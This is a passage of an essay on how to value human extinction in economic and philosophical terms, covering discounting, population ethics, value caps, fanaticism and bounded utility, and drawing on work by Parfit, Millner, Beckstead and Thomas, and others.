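People discount the future partly because they might not live to see it. A completely selfish person doesn't care whether they die alone or with everyone else. But people who care about their descendants can partly make up for their own mortality by having children, and nothing similar makes up for extinction. Suppose the population is constant, people care about later generations as much as their own, and they have no other reason for impatience. Growiec and Prettner show that each year's utility then counts for 1 − M times as much as the previous year's, where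 M is the yearly probability of extinction. The discount rate is therefore M and doesn't depend on individual death rates.

With a yearly risk of 0.1%, the future is then worth 1,000 years of today's utility, and with a yearly risk of 1% it is worth 100. Preventing a separate, immediate 1% chance of extinction therefore saves the equivalent of ten years in the first case and one year in the second. Deflecting an asteroid makes less sense if AI will probably kill everyone soon afterwards. This is the opposite of Martin and Pindyck's result for economic disasters, where background risks make people poorer and so raise their willingness to pay.

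The effect is much smaller when people also discount the future for other reasons. At an ordinary discount rate of 3%, raising the yearly risk of extinction from 0.1% to 1% lowers the value of the future by less than a quarter. The effect also depends on how long the danger lasts. If AI creates a 1% yearly risk for ten years and the world is safe afterwards, the value of everything after those ten years falls by less than 10%.

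Meanwhile, the reason for reducing the risk becomes stronger. Removing a 10% chance of extinction saves ten times as many lives as removing a 1% chance, and a slightly less valuable future offsets little of that difference. Growiec and Prettner allow for this as an exception, since people who believe that a particular measure will lower the risk can support it and become more patient at the same time. But Jones, and Shulman and Thornley, want governments to pay for exactly that kind of measure, so the paradox barely weakens their case.

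It applies more strongly to protection that takes decades to build. At a yearly risk of 1%, there is a 26% chance that everyone dies before a thirty-year programme is finished.

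## The view that extinction is not a fall in consumption

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) asks readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He believes that the difference between the two wars is greater than the difference between peace and the first war, though he expects most people to think the opposite. His reason is that the Earth will remain habitable for at least another billion years and civilisation began only a few thousand years ago, so the second war would destroy almost all of the history that humanity might have had.

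A bounded utility function and a value-of-life cap both measure how bad a catastrophe is for people who exist, so neither captures the difference Parfit sees between killing 99% of people and killing everyone. If every death has the same price, killing the first 99% costs 99 times as much as killing the last 1%. Parfit thinks killing the last 1% is by far the worse step because it also prevents all future lives. He notes that people who care little about the sum of happiness could agree with him, because extinction would also end progress in the sciences, the arts and the struggle for a just world.

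Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested Parfit's guess about public opinion, using a catastrophe that kills 80% of people instead of 99%. Among British participants who ranked the three outcomes in the expected order, only 23% thought the step from 80% to 100% was the greater loss. The share was 50% when the question included a reminder that humanity could recover and have a long future, and 77% when it described that future as a utopia. An American sample had lower figures (19%, 39% and 67%). Many people who disagree with Parfit apparently haven't thought about the future, but about half of the British participants still disagreed after the reminder.

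### The average view behind the dismal theorem

Millner traces the problem to an unstated assumption shared by Weitzman and his critics. Their models include consumption but not population size, so consumption can fall to zero while the population stays the same. Millner calls this "manifestly absurd". He argues that such a model can allow for changes in population only if it assumes average utilitarianism, which values an outcome by the average utility of the people alive in it.

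If welfare is measured by average utility, a catastrophe that painlessly killed half of humanity and left the survivors as rich as before would count as no loss. After extinction, the average is undefined because there is nobody left to average over. The models use U(0) instead, the utility of a person who consumes nothing, but after extinction there is no such person.

The average view also has problems unrelated to extinction. Suppose a choice produces either one person with a utility of 10 or two people with 8 each. The first option has the higher average. If the population also includes someone with a utility of 0 whom the choice doesn't affect, the averages become 5 and 5.3, and the second option ranks higher. Millner objects that the welfare of unaffected people should not change the ranking. Parfit imagines two possible last generations, one of ten people who suffer agony for fifty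 years and one of ten million who suffer it for fifty years minus a day. The average view implies that the first is worse.

### The value of an empty world

The best-known alternative is total utilitarianism, which multiplies average utility Ū by the number of people N. A utility of 0 now means a life that is just barely worth living. The main objection is that this view implies what Parfit called the repugnant conclusion, that a large enough population whose lives are barely worth living is better than a smaller population whose lives are excellent.

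Millner prefers critical-level utilitarianism, which the philosopher John Broome also supports. Its formula is

P = N(Ū − α)

where α is the critical level, the utility above which an extra life makes the world better. (It has no connection with Nordhaus's α, which measures risk aversion.) If α is above zero, adding people whose lives are barely worth living makes the world worse, so the repugnant conclusion no longer follows.

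The table compares the three views for a single period, with α set to 1.

| Outcome | People | Average utility, which is also the value on the average view | Value on the total view | Value on the critical-level view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today's world | 8 billion | 10 | 80 billion | 72 billion |
| Poor surviving world | 4 billion | 2 | 8 billion | 4 billion |
| Tiny miserable remnant | 10,000 | −50 | −500,000 | −510,000 |
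| Extinction | 0 | None | 0 | 0 |

On the average view, the miserable remnant is a much greater disaster than the poor world, but on the total view it is almost the same as extinction while it stays tiny, because so few people are left to suffer. Even if each person's utility were −50,000, the total would be −500 million, less than 1% in magnitude of what today's world is worth.

An empty world is worth zero on the total and critical-level views, however bad it would be for a person to consume nothing. A chance of extinction therefore no longer produces an infinity under CRRA utility, even if the utility function is unbounded. The loss from extinction is the value the world would otherwise have had, added up over all later periods.

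Economists still have to choose the level of consumption at which life is just worth living, where utility is zero. CRRA utility with η = 2 is negative at every level of consumption, so they have to add a constant. With today's consumption set to 1, today's utility is 9 if the threshold is a tenth of that consumption and 99 if it is a hundredth. This threshold plays the same role as Weitzman's D, and an error in it now affects the value of every future life.

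The choice of α also matters. With an α of 3, the poor world is worth −4 billion, so extinction would be better, even though everyone in that world has a life worth living. Millner accepts a related drawback, that the critical-level view can rank a small population with bad lives above a large one whose lives are barely worth living. He suggests that it might be worth keeping a small population alive for the sake of the species, even if their lives were unpleasant. But his formula doesn't support this, because any population with an average utility below α is worth less than an empty world.

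### When a shrinking population keeps the loss finite

Extinction itself no longer causes an infinite loss, but a population that shrinks towards zero still might, if the last survivors are miserable enough. Millner assumes that as consumption c approaches zero, average utility behaves like c^(1−η) and the expected population like c^θ. Total utility then behaves like c^(θ+1−η). It cannot diverge if

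θ > η − 1

This means the population has to fall faster than each survivor's misery grows. Halving consumption has to reduce the population by more than half if η is 2, and by more than seven-eighths if η is 4.

For example, suppose η is 2 and consumption falls to 1% of today's level, where utility is about −100. If θ is 2, one person in 10,000 survives, and total utility divided by the original population is −0.01. If θ is 0.5, one person in ten survives and the figure is −10. With the same θ and a hundredth of that consumption, it would be −100, and the loss would keep growing as consumption fell further.

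Millner thinks the population would probably fall exponentially, which satisfies the condition for any η. In reality it would reach zero sooner, since people starve long before their consumption reaches zero. He adds that only a bounded utility function guarantees a finite result for every possible risk to consumption, but on these views a finite result depends much less on the bound.

### How much future people add to the cap

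Weitzman's λ can include the value of future people's lives. Suppose λ is 100 for people alive today, who have an average of 40 years left. Each year of life is then worth 2.5 years' consumption. If the population stays at 8 billion and future years of life are worth as much as present ones, each further year that humanity survives adds 2.5 to λ. The last column applies the earlier formula for willingness to pay, with η = 2.

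| Future lost through extinction | λ | Share of one year's consumption given up to remove a 1-in-a-million risk |
|---|---|---|
| 40 years (people alive today) | 100 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 years | 2,500 | 0.25% |
| 1 million years | 2.5 million | 71% |
| 1 billion years | 2.5 billion | 99.96% |

The price of extinction is finite in every row, but in the last row it is 25 million times a cap based on present lives. If the critical level α were half of today's utility, each future year would add half as much.

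Rendall (2012), in *Mere Addition and the Separateness of Persons*, argues that the main reason to prevent extinction is that it is good for more people to have worthwhile lives. He recognizes that this reason seems to lead to the repugnant conclusion, which he tries to avoid by giving good lives priority over any number of mediocre ones. Others respond by limiting the total value of the future, which is a separate kind of bound.

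### Population ethics in a climate model

In *Intergenerational equity under catastrophic climate change* (2017), Méjean, Pottier and colleagues tested how much the choice between the average and total views affects policy. In their model, humanity has a 0.1% chance of going extinct each year, plus a probability b for each degree of warming above 1°C. They value a possible history by multiplying the average utility of everyone who ever lives by N^β, where N is the number of those people. The average view corresponds to β = 0 and the total view to β = 1.

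They compared doing nothing about emissions with limiting warming to 3°C or 2°C. With η = 1.5, the 2°C limit is best under the average view only if b is at least 1 in 100,000, but it is best under the total view even when b is 1 in 10 million, the smallest positive value they tried. When b is 1 in 10,000 or more, the 2°C limit is best for every β, so population ethics makes no difference to which policy is best. But the model includes only three policies, so two people who agree on the strictest could still disagree about how much more to spend.

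Méjean and colleagues had to run the model over a horizon of 10,000 years, long enough for humanity's chance of still being alive to fall close to zero. A shorter horizon left out much of the benefit of avoiding extinction and could wrongly make doing nothing look better than acting.

They also calculated what society should pay for a small reduction in extinction risk. The formula looks much like the one for the VSL, but they stress that it measures the willingness to add people to a population, whereas the VSL concerns longer lives for people who already exist.

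In a follow-up, *Opposite ethical views converge under the threat of catastrophic climate change* (2023), Méjean, Pottier and colleagues looked for the best total amount of carbon to emit. A stronger preference for large populations lowers this amount, but has little effect when η is very low or very high. Both extremes favour strict policies. A high η gives less weight to ordinary climate damage, which would fall on richer generations, but more weight to the catastrophe.

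### Counting only people who exist

Defenders of the value-of-life cap can reply that people who are never born lose nothing. On a person-affecting view, an outcome is worse only if it is worse for somebody, and the strictest version counts only people who already exist. On that version, the harm of extinction is the harm to everyone alive today, and the VSL is nearly the right measure of it. This doesn't make the cap low, since Jones reached his high spending figures without counting future generations.

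The cap is only "nearly" complete because people also care about having descendants and about the survival of humanity. If a catastrophe made everyone infertile but killed nobody, a calculation based on the VSL would put the loss at zero, yet people would surely pay a great deal to prevent it. On the total view, it would be almost as bad as killing everyone. When Schubert and colleagues asked about such a case, 47% of the British participants thought that the step from 80% to 100% of people becoming infertile was the greater loss, about twice the share who said so about deaths. In the American sample the share was 29%, which did not differ significantly from the share for deaths.

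The strict view has trouble accounting for ordinary harms to future people. Parfit's essay *The Further Future* gives the example of someone who leaves a man-trap on their land, where it maims a five-year-old child ten years later. The child did not exist when the person left the trap, but that does not excuse them. A more moderate view can count the harm to the child, because the child would have existed anyway.

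The essay's second example is a problem for the moderate view as well. A community chooses a risky energy policy that raises living standards for two centuries and then causes a catastrophe that kills thousands of people. By then, the policy has also changed who meets whom and which children are born. The victims would never have been born under the safe policy, so if their lives were worth living, the choice was worse for none of them. Parfit concludes that there must be some objection to the policy, but that it cannot be the usual objection that the policy harms people.

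This is a strong argument against limiting morality to harms to particular people, but it doesn't prove that creating happy people is good. Someone could hold that whoever will exist deserves a good life and still see no reason to ensure that anyone exists. Parfit admitted that he had not found a theory that solved all these problems. Public opinion doesn't settle the question either. When Schubert and colleagues asked Americans whether the world gets better if a happy person comes into existence, the average answer was 4.45 on a scale from 1 to 7, slightly above the midpoint.

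In a later survey, *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, most participants in the United States and China wanted governments to invest much more in preventing extinction, but treated it as one of several priorities, alongside healthcare and poverty. Asked how likely extinction would have to be before it became the highest priority, they typically answered about 30%. That answer is hard to reconcile with a λ in the millions, or even with a λ of 100, which would justify giving up half of a year's consumption to remove a 1% risk.

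### Discounting future lives

A discount rate can shrink the value of future generations without excluding them. At 2% a year, an endless future is worth 50 years of present utility, and the 40 years that people alive today have left are worth 27.5 years. Counting later generations then raises λ only from 100 to about 180. At 0.1% a year, counting them raises λ to about 2,500.

A rate of 2% has wide support. According to *Philosophers and economists agree on climate policy paths but for different reasons*, both professions largely favour it as the social discount rate. But this is a rate for consumption, and much of it may reflect the expectation that future people will be richer. Méjean and colleagues use the standard relation

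1 + ρ = (1 + δ)(1 + g)^η

where ρ is the discount rate for consumption, g is economic growth and δ is the discount rate for utility. If η is 1 and growth is 1.9%, a ρ of 2% implies a δ of only about 0.1%. The value of future lives depends on δ. Setting δ high means valuing people less because they are born later, which Méjean and colleagues reject as unfair.

Nordhaus uses a δ of 1.5%, chosen to match market interest rates. Bommier, Lanz and Zuber (2014), in *Models-as-Usual for Unusual Risks?*, show that interest rates can't settle the matter. In the standard model, a planner adds up discounted utility until civilisation collapses, and doesn't mind how risky that sum is. Their alternative planner has a δ of zero but dislikes risk to the total. If T is the total utility enjoyed before the collapse, this planner values it at

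(1 − e^(−εT))/ε

where a higher ε means stronger aversion to that risk. This planner also gives priority to the near future, because early generations are certain to benefit and later ones may never exist. If the yearly risk μ is constant and nobody can change it, the two planners can choose the same savings and produce the same interest rate.

The two planners disagree once society can reduce the risk. The second would then pay 1 + δ/μ times as much as the first for a small reduction, where δ is the first planner's discount rate and μ is the yearly risk. The choice of model therefore matters most when the risk is very small. With δ at 1.5%, the second planner would pay about 1,500 times as much if the yearly risk is 0.001%, 16 times as much if it is 0.1%, and 2.5 times as much if it is 1%.

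In simulations of climate policy, switching to the second planner had about the same effect as multiplying the risk by 100. At the lower of two risk levels, the standard planner barely changed its policy, while the second planner kept greenhouse gases below twice their pre-industrial concentration. When Bommier and colleagues lowered δ to 0.1% in the standard model, the two planners made similar choices.

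The second planner prefers a fixed number of deaths to a gamble with the same average number. To this planner, a 1% chance that everyone dies is worse than 1% of people dying for certain, which fits many people's intuitions better than Martin and Pindyck's model does. The economist Marc Fleurbaey has argued for the opposite preference, because the outcome is unequal when some people die and others live, whereas everyone shares the same fate in extinction.

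These simulations still depend on the choice of a consumption floor. Bommier and colleagues usually treat life after the collapse as equivalent to consuming $1,000 a year, but use $10 a year for a collapse that might represent extinction. With their utility function, the lower figure makes each lost year count about 180 times as much.

### How much future to expect

The philosopher David Thorstad argues that the future is probably worth much less than people who worry about extinction assume. Harris (2023), in *Summary*, explains the argument of his paper *High Risk, Low Reward*. In the simplest model, each century has the same value v and the same probability r of extinction. The expected value of the future is then

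v(1 − r)/r

which is 4v if the risk is 20% per century and 49v if it is 2%. Halving the risk for this century only adds half a century's value in both cases, from 4v to 4.5v or from 49v to 49.5v. Removing this century's risk completely adds exactly v. When the risk is higher, there is more of it to remove but less future to save, and in this model the two effects cancel out.

Thorstad argues against the claim that reducing extinction risk is overwhelmingly more important than anything else. His argument weakens the case for a high cap much less. With a risk of 20% per century, the expected future is 400 years. The calculation used in the table above then gives a λ of 1,000, the same as Weitzman's illustrative figure for a civilisation. At that value, people should give up half of a year's consumption to remove an immediate 0.1% risk.

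The future is far more valuable if humanity is living through a "time of perils", a dangerous period after which the risk falls to a very low level and stays there. Thorstad doubts the usual reasons for expecting this. He sees little evidence that humanity will become wise enough to lower the risk, and settlements on other planets would not protect people from misaligned AI or engineered diseases. He gives more weight to the argument that richer societies buy more safety, but objects that technology drives the worst risks more than consumption does. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's later model, better technology directly raises the risk, which partly answers this objection, but the model still assumes that society can buy enough safety.

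In the discussion under Harris's summary, the commenter Larks complains that Thorstad sets AI aside in a footnote, although it is the main reason people believe in a time of perils. AI that reliably did what people wanted might permanently reduce the other dangers. Another commenter, titotal, answers that even halving a 20% risk forever would only raise the value of the future from 4v to 9v. Wei Dai replies that a permanent 10% risk is implausible, because a technologically mature civilisation could defend itself against every known threat and would have few new technologies left to surprise it.

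*Extinction risk and longtermism* objects more generally to the assumption of constant risk. Humanity is exposed to asteroids and nuclear weapons for as long as they exist, but it may face the danger from superintelligent AI only once, during the transition to such AI. Superintelligent AI may also be impossible, in which case the danger never existed. A model that repeats the same risk every century counts dangers like this one many times.

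Uncertainty about the risk also makes a long future more likely. The Stern Review, a British government report on climate change, assumed a 0.1% yearly chance of extinction, which gives humanity less than one chance in 22,000 of lasting 10,000 years. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng thinks that rate is at least ten times too high. If Stern's rate and a rate one-tenth as high are equally likely to be right, the chance of lasting 10,000 years is about 18%.

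The same essay suggests a 5% or 10% probability that something will secure humanity's long-term survival. One commenter asked why it should not be 0.5% or 50%, and the author replied that it was a subjective judgement. If "long-term" means a million years, a 5% probability makes the expected future at least 50,000 years and λ at least 125,000. If it means a billion years, λ is at least 125 million. The loss assigned to extinction therefore depends mainly on the longest future that anyone takes seriously, much as Weitzman's result depended on the lowest level of consumption.

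## The view that the value of the whole future is itself bounded

If the loss from extinction includes future lives, a small chance of a very long future can put λ in the millions. A floor under each person's utility doesn't prevent this, because the number of people has no limit. The analogous reply is to cap the total value of all future lives.

### Fanaticism

A ceiling solves the problem known as fanaticism. A theory is fanatical if, for every finite good and every probability above zero, it ranks that probability of some larger finite good above the certainty of the smaller one. Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* gives the example of a donor with $2,000. Spending it on mosquito nets will certainly save one life. Spending it on research into computers made of positronium, a form of matter that will be common in the far future, has a tiny chance of making infinitely many blissful simulated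 lives possible. If value is the total of all good lives and the donor maximises expected value, the research is better even if its chance of success is 1 in 10^100 and the nets would save a billion lives. The same is true if the number of simulated lives is finite but large enough.

Russell (2021), in *On two arguments for Fanaticism*, discusses a real argument of this kind by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom estimated that our supercluster of galaxies could hold 10^23 people, and argued that cutting the risk of an existential catastrophe by 1 in 10^24 would do more good than saving 100,000 lives. Anyone who gave up saving those lives for such a small reduction in risk would almost certainly achieve nothing. Russell considers the puzzle practical, because people can already choose between preventing thousands of cases of malaria and very slightly reducing the risk of a catastrophe from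 climate change, artificial intelligence or pandemics.

### A ceiling on the value of future lives

Suppose the value of n future lives is

n/(n + 10^11)

Extinction now has a value of 0, and the value approaches 1 as n grows. It reaches one half at 10^11 lives, roughly the number of people who have ever lived. On a linear scale, a future of 10^16 lives is worth a million times as much as a future of 10^10 lives. Under this formula their values are about 1 and 0.09, so the larger future is worth only 11 times as much.

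The table shows how likely a larger future has to be before it is worth giving up a guaranteed 10^10 lives for it, if the alternative to the larger future is extinction.

| Larger future | Probability needed on a linear scale | Probability needed under the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 10^12 lives | 1% | 10% |
| 10^16 lives | 0.0001% | 9.1% |
| 10^30 lives | 10^(−20) | 9.1% |

No future, however large, justifies the gamble at a probability below about 9%.

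The ceiling also limits λ. If each life lasts 80 years, 10^10 lives amount to a century at today's population, which adds 250 to λ by the calculation in the previous section. If value rises linearly with the number of lives, 10^16 lives add 250 million, and people should give up more than 99% of a year's consumption to remove a 1-in-a-million risk of extinction. With the ceiling, 10^16 lives add about 2,750, and people should give up about 0.3%.

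This depends on how quickly value approaches its ceiling. If value reached half its ceiling at 10^20 lives instead of 10^11, the larger future would again be worth almost a million times as much as the smaller one. Weitzman's complaint that bounds are arbitrary therefore applies here too, and there is no equivalent of the VSL to narrow the choice.

### Passing up enormous gains

The main drawback of a ceiling is that it sometimes makes people refuse what looks like an excellent trade. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) illustrates this with a dying person who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a 99.9% chance of ten years, then for 100 years at 99.9% of that probability, and so on. Each trade seems worth making, but after 50,000 of them the person has less than one chance in 10^21 of living for 10^50,000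 years, and predictably dies that night.

Beckstead and Thomas use the example to prove that every theory has one of three unattractive features. A reckless theory is fanatical in the sense above. A timid theory sometimes refuses a slightly lower probability of winning, no matter how large the finite increase in the prize. The third kind of theory denies that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. The proof follows the devil's method. If a theory is not timid, a big enough prize can always make up for a small cut in probability. A finite number of small cuts can take the probability from certainty to any level above zero. If the theory also accepts that A is better than C in such cases, the last gamble must be better than the original sure thing.

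A ceiling on value leads to timidity. If the devil started with 10^10 lives and multiplied them by ten at each step, someone using the formula above would accept four trades and stop at 10^14 lives. The value of 10^14 lives is 1/1.001 of the ceiling, so even an infinite future would not be worth a further 0.1% cut in probability.

That refusal may not seem very strange, since so much is already at stake. Beckstead and Thomas therefore give a case in which the possible loss is trivial. A raffle ticket offers a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives. The organisers propose that a win save 10,000 lives instead, except that one win in a hundred would save only 999. This is clearly an improvement. They then repeat the change, each time multiplying the main prize by ten and reducing the smaller prize by one life. After 1,000 changes, the ticket offers a 9.9% chance of saving 10^1003 lives and otherwise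 saves nobody. A timid theory has to reject at least one of these changes. Under the formula, raising the main prize from 10^24 to 10^25 lives is not worth a 0.1% chance of saving one life fewer.

In their other example, a person chooses between prizes of 10^10 and 10^80 years of happy life, then flips an ordinary coin. If it lands heads, they get the prize. If it lands tails, they suffer an hour of misery, plus one extra second if they chose the larger prize. If the value of 10^10 years is close enough to the ceiling, avoiding that extra second is worth more than all the additional years.

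Defenders of a ceiling can answer that unbounded value has worse implications. The St. Petersburg gamble has infinite expected value, so it is better than every outcome it can produce. Someone who took it would regret any outcome and would trade that outcome for another play. Beckstead and Thomas show that every reckless theory, whether or not it uses expected utility, allows gambles of this kind unless it rejects the even more basic principle that one option is at least as good as another if it turns out at least as well whatever happens.

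Reckless theories also rank any chance of an infinite good above any finite good. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a civilisation that has become almost certain that infinite value is impossible. It can spend its resources on an excellent finite society or on research into infinite value. If it followed a reckless theory, it would probably spend nearly everything on the research and continue even as the evidence against success grew.

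Wilkinson replies that intuitions against fanaticism deserve little weight because people handle small probabilities badly. In one experiment he cites, subjects would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss. This objection is fair, but it also weakens the case against a ceiling, because intuitions about the raffle concern numbers that nobody can picture.

### Dependence on past and distant lives

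The formula counts only future lives. If it also counted past lives, the 10^11 people who have already lived would put the world's value at half its ceiling. Adding 10^10 future lives would then raise the value by 0.024 and adding 10^16 would raise it by 0.5, so the larger future would be worth about 21 times as much as the smaller one instead of 11 times.

This can change what people should do. Suppose they can choose between 10^10 more lives for certain and a 6% chance of 10^16. With 100 billion past lives, the gamble is worthwhile at any probability above 4.8%, so they should take it. If historians found that only 50 billion people had ever lived, the threshold would rise to 6.3% and they should refuse. It seems absurd that a decision about the future should depend on how many people lived in ancient Egypt. Wilkinson calls this the Egyptology Objection, a name philosophers first used for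 a similar criticism of the average view.

Lives in distant galaxies create the same difficulty, and Beckstead and Thomas give an extreme version. To illustrate it with numbers that fit the formula, suppose that another galaxy contains either 10^24 happy lives or none, with equal probability. A large programme would create 10^36 lives here if that galaxy is inhabited. A small programme would create 10^24 lives here with a probability of 1 in 2 trillion, and only if that galaxy is empty. The large programme creates a trillion times as many lives with a trillion times the probability. But the formula makes the small one about ten times as valuable, because the large one adds lives only when those in the other galaxy have already brought total value close to the ceiling.

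A ceiling on value can even make long shots the better choice, which it was supposed to prevent. Beckstead and Thomas describe a utopia whose historians believe the past was also excellent but cannot rule out a conspiracy to hide its horrors. If the past contained 10^16 good lives, a benefit to one person today counts only a ten-billionth as much as it would if the past had contained none. Even if the conspiracy theory has a probability of 1 in 1,000, it is better to help 2,000 people only if the theory is true than to help 10 billion people only if it is false.

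Russell replies that people who reject the ceiling also have to let distant lives matter. He starts with a coin that is flipped until it lands heads. If the first heads comes on flip n, lottery W creates 2^n lives. Lotteries X and Y have the same probabilities as W, but each prize is one life smaller, so W is better than either. A second coin determines how their prizes line up.

| Lottery | Lives if the additional coin lands heads | Lives if it lands tails |
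|---|---|---|
| W | 2^n | 2^n |
| X | 1 | 2^(n+1) − 1 |
| Y | 2^(n+1) − 1 | 1 |
| X and Y together | 2^(n+1) | 2^(n+1) |

Suppose one lottery takes place here and another in a distant galaxy. If distant events never matter, then W in both places must be better than X here and Y there, since W is better in each place. But both arrangements create exactly 2^(n+1) lives whatever happens, so they must be equally good.

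This shows that complete independence from distant lives is impossible if only the number of lives matters, but it doesn't affect the two sides equally. The contradiction requires lotteries with infinitely many possible outcomes. Russell accepts that a fanatical theory can ignore distant lives in every choice with finitely many outcomes, whereas the ceiling makes them matter in ordinary choices too. He doubts that independence limited to finite cases has any justification of its own once the general principle has failed.

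Wilkinson also raises what he calls the Indology Objection against people who agree that known past events are irrelevant but still reject fanaticism. They must sometimes think that a risky option is no better than a safe one, whatever happened in the ancient Indus Valley. He shows that if they are uncertain enough about the value of what happened there, the risky option can give them at least as good a chance of reaching every level of total value, and a better chance of reaching some. The risky option is then better by stochastic dominance, a principle almost everyone accepts. So they should choose it while knowing that enough archaeology would change their minds, whatever it uncovered.

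Russell points out that fanatics, too, can know in advance that more information would change their minds, whatever it turned out to be. Suppose there are two separate St. Petersburg gambles, one with slightly better prizes. Fanatics prefer that one, but once they learn what it has paid, they value the other, still unplayed, above that finite prize. Maximising expected utility avoids this problem if utility has a ceiling and a floor.

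Some bounded functions also avoid dependence on known past lives. Russell gives one, −2^(−n). Adapted to the example, it becomes 1 − 2^(−n/10^11), which makes the larger future worth about 15 times as much as the smaller one. Counting 10^11 past lives halves the value of both futures, so the ratio stays the same. The historians' estimate therefore no longer matters, though the case of the uncertain galaxy is still a problem.

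Another option is to apply the ceiling only to the value humanity adds to the universe. In *No Easy Eutopia*, an essay for the research organisation Forethought, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) explain why a ceiling on the value of the whole universe may achieve little. The universe is probably so large, and contains so many other civilisations, that humanity can change its total value only slightly, and any smooth curve is almost straight over such a small range. If 10^20 lives exist elsewhere, the formula again makes the larger future worth nearly a million times as much as the smaller one.

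A ceiling on humanity's own contribution is harder to undo, but it can violate stochastic dominance. Suppose another galaxy contains 10^12 lives or none, with equal probability. People can choose a safe option, which adds 10^12 lives here in either case, or a gamble, which adds one more than 2 × 10^12 only if the other galaxy is empty. The safe option gives the universe an equal chance of 10^12 or 2 × 10^12 lives. The gamble gives the same chances but with one extra life in the better case, so it is better for the universe. But judged by humanity's contribution, the gamble has a value of 0.48 and the safe option 0.91. Russell describes a similar view that avoids this inconsistency by bounding the value of each region separately. Its drawback is that no gain in one galaxy, however large, can make up for some losses in another.

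### Whether bad lives need a bound too

A large future might also contain lives so bad that it would be better if nobody lived them. The ceiling can apply to good lives alone, to good and bad lives separately, or to the number of good lives minus the number of bad ones. The table gives the value of a future with 10^16 good lives under each approach. Where the ceiling doesn't apply to bad lives, each bad life subtracts as much value as the first good life adds. Extinction is worth 0 in every case.

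| Bad lives | Only good lives bounded | Good and bad lives bounded separately | Net number bounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10^11 (one per 100,000 good lives) | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 10^13 (one per 1,000 good lives) | −99 | 0.01 | 1 |

If the total value of good lives is bounded but the total disvalue of bad lives is not, a large enough future in which 99.9% of people flourish is far worse than extinction. The larger a civilisation grows, the smaller the share of bad lives needed to outweigh the good ones. A bound meant to moderate the case for preventing extinction can therefore imply that extinction would be better.

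Leaving bad lives unbounded also brings back fanaticism in negative form, since a tiny chance of enough suffering outweighs any certain loss. Russell's function, which solved the problem of past lives, is especially vulnerable. If bad lives count as negative values of n, a future with 10^13 more bad lives than good ones has a value of about −10^30. A 1-in-10^30 chance of it would cancel the value of the best possible future. Russell proves that, under some fairly modest assumptions, any theory on which known distant events make no difference has to be fanatical about goods, bads or both.

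A lower bound on the value of bad lives prevents negative fanaticism, but Beckstead and Thomas consider it even less plausible than an upper bound, because further years of misery do not seem to matter less as they accumulate. A lower bound also encourages reckless gambles with suffering. If the formula applies to bad lives, a 99% chance of 10^20 miserable lives and a 1% chance of none is slightly better than 10^13 miserable lives for certain.

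Moorhouse and MacAskill reject any meaningful floor for similar reasons. Suppose the world is close to the floor. If good and bad lives have separate bounds, adding a few good lives could justify adding any number of bad ones. If the bound applies to the net number, it could be worth taking an even gamble between vastly more suffering and just enough good lives to offset the suffering that already exists.

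A bound on the net number has another odd result, even without a floor. A future with 10^16 good lives and 10^16 bad ones is worth 0, the same as extinction. Adding 10^12 good lives increases the population by only 0.005% but raises the value to 0.91.

Moorhouse and MacAskill think the least implausible bounded view treats good and bad lives separately and sets no lower limit on value. On this view, a future must be almost perfect to achieve most of its possible value. Suppose that a good society confined to our solar system would already reach at least half of the upper limit, and that a later civilisation fills all 10^22 stars within reach. If that civilisation devotes one part in 10^22 of its resources to bad things, it produces a whole star system's worth of them. Even if goods and bads have equal weight, that removes at least half of the value the future could have had.

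### Being unsure whether value has a ceiling

People who find a ceiling on value plausible may still give some credence to total utilitarianism, which sets no ceiling. Beckstead and Thomas show that even a small credence brings fanaticism back if people treat moral uncertainty like any other uncertainty and maximise expected utility. Each person's overall utility function is then a weighted sum of the functions they consider possible, and the sum is unbounded if any of those functions is.

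For example, if the formula gets 99% of the weight and a linear scale on which the first life has the same value gets 1%, a future of 10^16 lives is worth about 11,000 times as much as a future of 10^10 lives. Under the formula alone, it is worth 11 times as much. Beckstead and Thomas note that people can avoid this by acting on whichever theory they find most probable. They would then give no weight to total utilitarianism even if their credence in it were 49%.

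### Ignoring tiny probabilities

Another remedy is to leave value unbounded but ignore outcomes whose probability is below some threshold. According to a summary of Petra Kosonen's paper *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future*, this protects people from Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger asks for money and promises an astronomical reward.

The simplest version of the rule fails because an outcome's probability depends on how finely someone describes it. Ten more years of happy life may have a probability of one half, but each exact way of spending those years is extremely unlikely, so a person who listed them separately would have to ignore them all. Beckstead and Thomas fix this by ranking each option's outcomes from worst to best and ignoring only the two ends of the list, except to break ties.

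The philosopher Nicholas Smith defends ignoring probabilities below a threshold because people cannot calculate with perfect precision. He argues that a rule that lets them ignore outcomes with a probability of zero should therefore also allow for a small error. Wilkinson replies that the new rule would need a margin of error too, and so would the next one, until people could ignore everything. The philosopher Bradley Monton argues that maximising expected value works well only over a very long run of decisions, whereas each person lives once. Wilkinson accepts that this argument has some force for choices about one's own life, but he thinks it is weaker for moral choices, because countless people make them and the results add up.

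A threshold has an advantage over a ceiling when probabilities are moderate, as in the coin toss with 10^10 or 10^80 years of life, because it still ranks options by expected value and so gives the natural answer. Its worst results occur near the threshold. A chance of creating 10^80 lives that is just below the threshold is no better than a chance of creating a single life that is just above it. Fanaticism also persists just above the threshold. If the threshold is 1 in 100,000, someone should still give up 10^10 certain lives for a 1.1-in-100,000 chance of 10^16.

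The two remedies differ most when the risk of extinction is substantial but each policy changes it only slightly. Suppose a policy lowers that risk from 1% to 0.9999%. The probability of extinction is well above the threshold either way, so the repaired rule counts the difference in full. If 10^16 future lives are at stake, the policy is worth 10^10 lives. Bostrom's argument also survives, because the rule ignores only risks that are themselves tiny. Of the two remedies, only a bound on value limits how much such a small reduction can be worth.

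## How probable extinction must be before a bound stops mattering

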